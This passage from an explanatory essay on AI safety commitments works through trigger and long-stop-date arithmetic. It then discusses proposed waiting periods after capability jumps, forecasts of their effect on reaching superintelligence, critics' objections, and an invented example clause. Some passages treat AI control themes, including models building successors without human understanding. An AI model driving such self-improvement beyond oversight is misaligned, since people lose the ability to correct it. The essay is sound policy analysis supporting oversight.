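months unprotected = 18/36 × 9 = 4.5

months of early duty = 18/36 × 9 = 4.5

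Moving the date to month 12 protects people much better, but the duty usually starts long before they need it:

months unprotected = 6/36 × 3 = 0.5

months of early duty = 30/36 × 15 = 12.5

With a trigger alone, the developer has no duty to start work early, so it starts when it accepts the warning sign. It then has 3 months left but needs 12, which leaves people unprotected for 9 months.

Now suppose the developer starts work immediately. Its duty begins when it accepts the warning sign or at month 24, whichever comes first, but not before month 12, when the safeguards will be ready. People are unprotected only if the ability arrives before month 12, which again gives an average of 0.5 months. The early duty depends on when the ability arrives:

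| Ability arrives | Duty begins | Average months early | Share of cases | Months added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 6–12 | Month 12 | 0 | 6/36 | 0 |
| Months 12–15 | Month 12 | 1.5 | 3/36 | 0.125 |
| Months 15–27 | 3 months before the ability | 3 | 12/36 | 1 |
| Months 27–42 | Month 24 | 10.5 | 15/36 | 4.375 |

The last column adds up to 5.5 months.

Detection may be slower than this. If the developer takes 9 months to accept the sign, it does so 3 months after the ability has arrived. With a trigger alone, people are then unprotected for 3 + 12 = 15 months. Under the combined rule, the average is:

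months unprotected = (3/36 × 4.5) + (12/36 × 3) + (3/36 × 1.5) = 1.5

These terms cover arrivals in months 6–9, 9–21 and 21–24. For later arrivals, the safeguards are already in place. Averaged over all arrivals, the duty starts 18/36 × 9 = 4.5 months early.

The next table compares all the rules and adds one with an early start but no long-stop date. Each cell gives the months unprotected, followed by the months of early duty.

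| Rule | Sign accepted 3 months late | Sign accepted 9 months late |
|---|---|---|
| Date at month 24 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 4.5 and 4.5 |
| Date at month 12 | 0.5 and 12.5 | 0.5 and 12.5 |
| Work begins at the trigger | 9 and 0 | 15 and 0 |
| Work begins now; due at the trigger | 0.5 and 2.4 | 3.1 and 0 |
| Work begins now; due at the trigger or month 24 | 0.5 and 5.5 | 1.5 and 4.5 |

Most of the gain in protection comes from starting early. With the 3-month lag, a developer that begins now cuts the unprotected period from 9 months to 0.5, even without a long-stop date. A developer that has both the trigger and the month-24 date, but begins work only when one of them requires it, would still leave people unprotected for 3.4 months on average (9/36 × 9 + 9/36 × 4.5).

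The long-stop date protects against slow detection. It cuts the unprotected period from 3.1 months to 1.5 when the developer is slow to accept the sign, but if the developer accepts it promptly, the date adds about three months of early duty and no protection. The trigger spares the developer most of the unnecessary duty that a fixed date at month 12 would impose.

The calculation leaves out the cost of building safeguards that nobody may need for years. It also assumes that the warning sign never gives a false alarm and that safeguards built in the first year will still work in the fourth, which is doubtful for jailbreak filters. A drafter who expects safeguards to go out of date quickly might first require only the parts that take longest to build, such as secure computing facilities, and leave the filters until later.

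### Long-stop dates and scheduled reviews

The purpose of a long-stop date depends on the condition it is paired with. Pairing it with a capability trigger protects the public if the developer is slow to notice that a model has the capability. Pairing it with a readiness condition, like the one the Commission proposed for the AI Act, limits how long missing standards can delay a duty.

In the example with slow detection, moving the long-stop date from month 24 to month 30 lengthens the average unprotected period from 1.5 months to 2, but shortens the early duty from 4.5 months to 2. A drafter worried about a pandemic would probably keep month 24, though month 30 may be better for a less serious harm.

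A drafter can also set dates for mandatory reviews of the threshold itself. The need is clearest for thresholds based on training compute. In October 2026 David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, criticised a draft safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems. Sacks argued that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

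A fixed compute threshold will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, but raising it could exempt some dangerous models, since better algorithms keep reducing the compute such models need. A yearly review would at least require an agency to decide which problem is worse at the time, and would let it add a capability test for models near the threshold.

The law must also settle what happens if the agency misses the review deadline. If the old threshold expired, companies would have a reason to delay the review. If it stayed in force, companies that wanted a change would press the agency to finish. American agencies have missed about half of the deadlines Congress set for them, so this default could apply about as often as the result of a review completed on time.

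### A waiting period after each jump in ability

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should slow the growth of their models' abilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His November essay proposed doing part of this by law. After training a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

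Here, a model that shows a jump in capability triggers a waiting period of fixed length. If a company finished training such a model on 1 March, a 60-day wait would last until 30 April. In the meantime, staff could test the model or use it for safety research, but they couldn't use it to develop a more capable successor. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without people intervening or understanding how.

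Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that the company had used the time to move staff to security and monitoring. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, it will wait longer. The delay combines a date with a readiness condition, though Anthropic alone decides whether it has met it.

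Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect of such waits using a forecasting model from his organisation, the AI Futures Project. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week delay in training would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues during it. Lifland thinks this last figure is slightly too low.

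In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same organisation's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated a delay of 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day wait. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies again to each new AI model. It is still fairly short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

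The two estimates support each other less than they seem to because they rely on the same forecasting model. Lifland also assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, which he called generous. Even on these assumptions, a wait of 60 to 90 days would add less than the extra year or two that Amodei had written could greatly reduce the risk.

### Measuring the jump

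A law would have to define "significantly greater". If it compared each model with the one just before it, a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements. The law could prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

Companies have begun to discuss a common scale. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of its training. This loss is often expressed as perplexity, where a lower number is better. A perplexity of 8 is about the uncertainty of choosing between eight equally likely next words.

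Pachocki proposed that companies each adopt a series of shared limits, based on loss and other measurements. Each limit would be a capability trigger. A company would not cross it until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures in response. But he pointed out that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company could make a model much better at AI research without changing its pretraining loss. Like training compute, loss is hard to dispute once measured, but a limit based on loss alone would miss some of the most important abilities.

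### Objections to the pacing proposals

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from smaller ones. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that the rules would create fixed costs that big developers can absorb but that would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. The arithmetic supports his argument if the rules apply to small firms. To use invented figures, a compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, and 40% for one with $50 million.

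This objection is stronger against a low compute threshold than against the waiting period. Amodei's wait would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so a business that adapts an existing model to process invoices would not have to wait. Lawmakers could make this explicit by exempting any developer whose models are well behind the frontier. They would still need a reliable way to tell when a small company had caught up.

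In September, Sacks argued for disciplining AI companies through product liability rather than official approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability needs no threshold and applies to every company. The EU's strict product liability rules start on 9 December 2026, so Europe may soon provide some evidence of how well liability works for AI.

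Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and would not let a company escape a lawsuit just because it had followed the regulations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability alone would not give companies good enough incentives. A company that could cause more damage than it could pay for has too little reason to prevent the worst cases, so liability is better suited to common failures that a company can pay for than to a pandemic.

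Other critics object to who is making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He also points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

Whether the leader would benefit depends on the law's wording. Anthropic's own wait applies to a model that "advances the frontier", so a rival that is only catching up might never have to wait, which would shrink the leader's advantage. If the law compared each model with the same company's previous one, every company would wait and the leader could keep its advantage. Karpf's concern is a good reason to have lawmakers choose between these versions, since each company will probably prefer the one that suits its position.

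Some people who want to slow AI down think the waits are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Even if all research stopped for 14 days each time, the six waits would total only 84 days. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first.

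If Lifland is right about how much time safety research needs, a wait of 60 to 90 days will not be enough, but it could still be useful as practice. Companies and regulators would learn how to define a jump, check that nobody was using the new model for forbidden research, and decide when to lengthen the wait. Lifland supports both the proposal and Anthropic's experiment partly for this reason.

Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how to control the overall pace of AI development. Amodei would block the training or release of models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland would limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A compute limit is easier to check and works even when nobody can agree on how dangerous a model is. However, it slows careful and careless companies equally, while a capability threshold rewards those that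 improve their safeguards. Capability tests have often produced ambiguous results, so the compute limit seems the safer choice until the tests get better, provided that someone adjusts it as algorithms improve.

None of these plans has an enforcer yet. OpenAI's leaders have also called for shared limits that would rise as companies prove their safeguards, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that their essay gives governments no role and proposes no enforcement. Amodei wants Congress to act, but VandeHei and Allen observed in early December that it had passed no new law in the eleven weeks since his first essay.

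### Drafting one clause

Someone writing a commitment can apply these points to the five parts introduced at the start. The example clause below is for a developer that expects its models to become able to guide a small criminal group through an attack on a hospital's computer network. The clause, its dates and its amounts are invented, and it assumes, as in the worked example, that safeguards take 12 months to build.

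It helps to write the duty before the trigger, because the time needed to build the safeguards determines when work must start. The duty should describe a result that someone can test, such as a filter that skilled testers fail to get past in 200 hours, rather than "strong protections", which could mean almost anything. The developer should also say what it will do if the model gains the ability before the safeguards are ready. The combined rule in the worked example left people unprotected in such cases. Keeping the model off the market would protect them from misuse by outsiders, but not from theft or misuse by staff.

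The trigger should be a warning sign that appears before the dangerous ability, such as a model breaking into a simulated network that is easier to attack than a real hospital's. The long-stop date should fall early enough to be useful if the evaluator misses the sign.

The evaluator needs a rule for doubtful cases. When METR studied AI's effect on research at Anthropic, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another evaluator might have the same trouble with hacking tests. The clause should therefore state how likely it must be that the ability exists before the duty begins. It should also let the evaluator publish its conclusion even if the evidence stays secret.

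The developer will need some freedom to change the clause, but it should not be able to do so just before an inconvenient result. A notice period helps, and so does a rule that the old wording still applies to any model already in training. If the developer wants an exception in case a rival acts recklessly, it should have to announce when it uses the exception and say which safeguards it will keep.

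The penalty for a breach should grow the longer the breach lasts, so that a developer already six months late still has a reason to hurry. Hiding a breach should carry a larger penalty than reporting it.

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| What the promiser must do | We will begin building filters, user checks and monitoring on 1 January 2027. Skilled outside testers must fail to get past them in 200 hours. From the start date below, we will not offer any model that may have this ability without them. |
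| What starts it | The duty starts on 1 January 2029, or earlier if the evaluator reports the warning sign, but not before 1 January 2028. If the sign appears before 2028, we will keep the model off the market until the safeguards pass. |
| Who measures | An evaluator that the regulator appoints will test our most capable model every three months and before each release. It will report the sign if it thinks the chance that the sign is present is above 10%, and will publish its conclusion within 30 days. |
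| Who may change it | Our board may change this clause after 90 days' public notice and a published opinion from the evaluator. No change applies to a model already in training. |
| What failure costs | We will withdraw the model until the safeguards pass and pay 1% of its daily sales for each day of the breach, rising by one percentage point a week. We will pay double for any breach that we do not report within 15 days. |

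A company could adopt most of this wording voluntarily, but it would need a contract or a law to make the payments enforceable and to give the regulator its role. It might also reject the promise to keep a model off the market, because that could cost far more than the filters. It could instead promise to offer the model only to vetted users until the safeguards passed. This would protect the public less, but the company might be more likely to keep the promise.

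Before anyone signs, the drafter should test the clause on several hypothetical cases. In one, the evaluator reports the sign in March 2027, when work on the filters has barely begun. In another, the sign never appears and the long-stop date arrives. In a third, a rival releases a similar model without safeguards a week before the developer's launch. Two people working through each case separately should agree on the day the duty starts, what the developer must do that day and who can excuse it. If they disagree, the drafter can fix the wording before any model is waiting for release.
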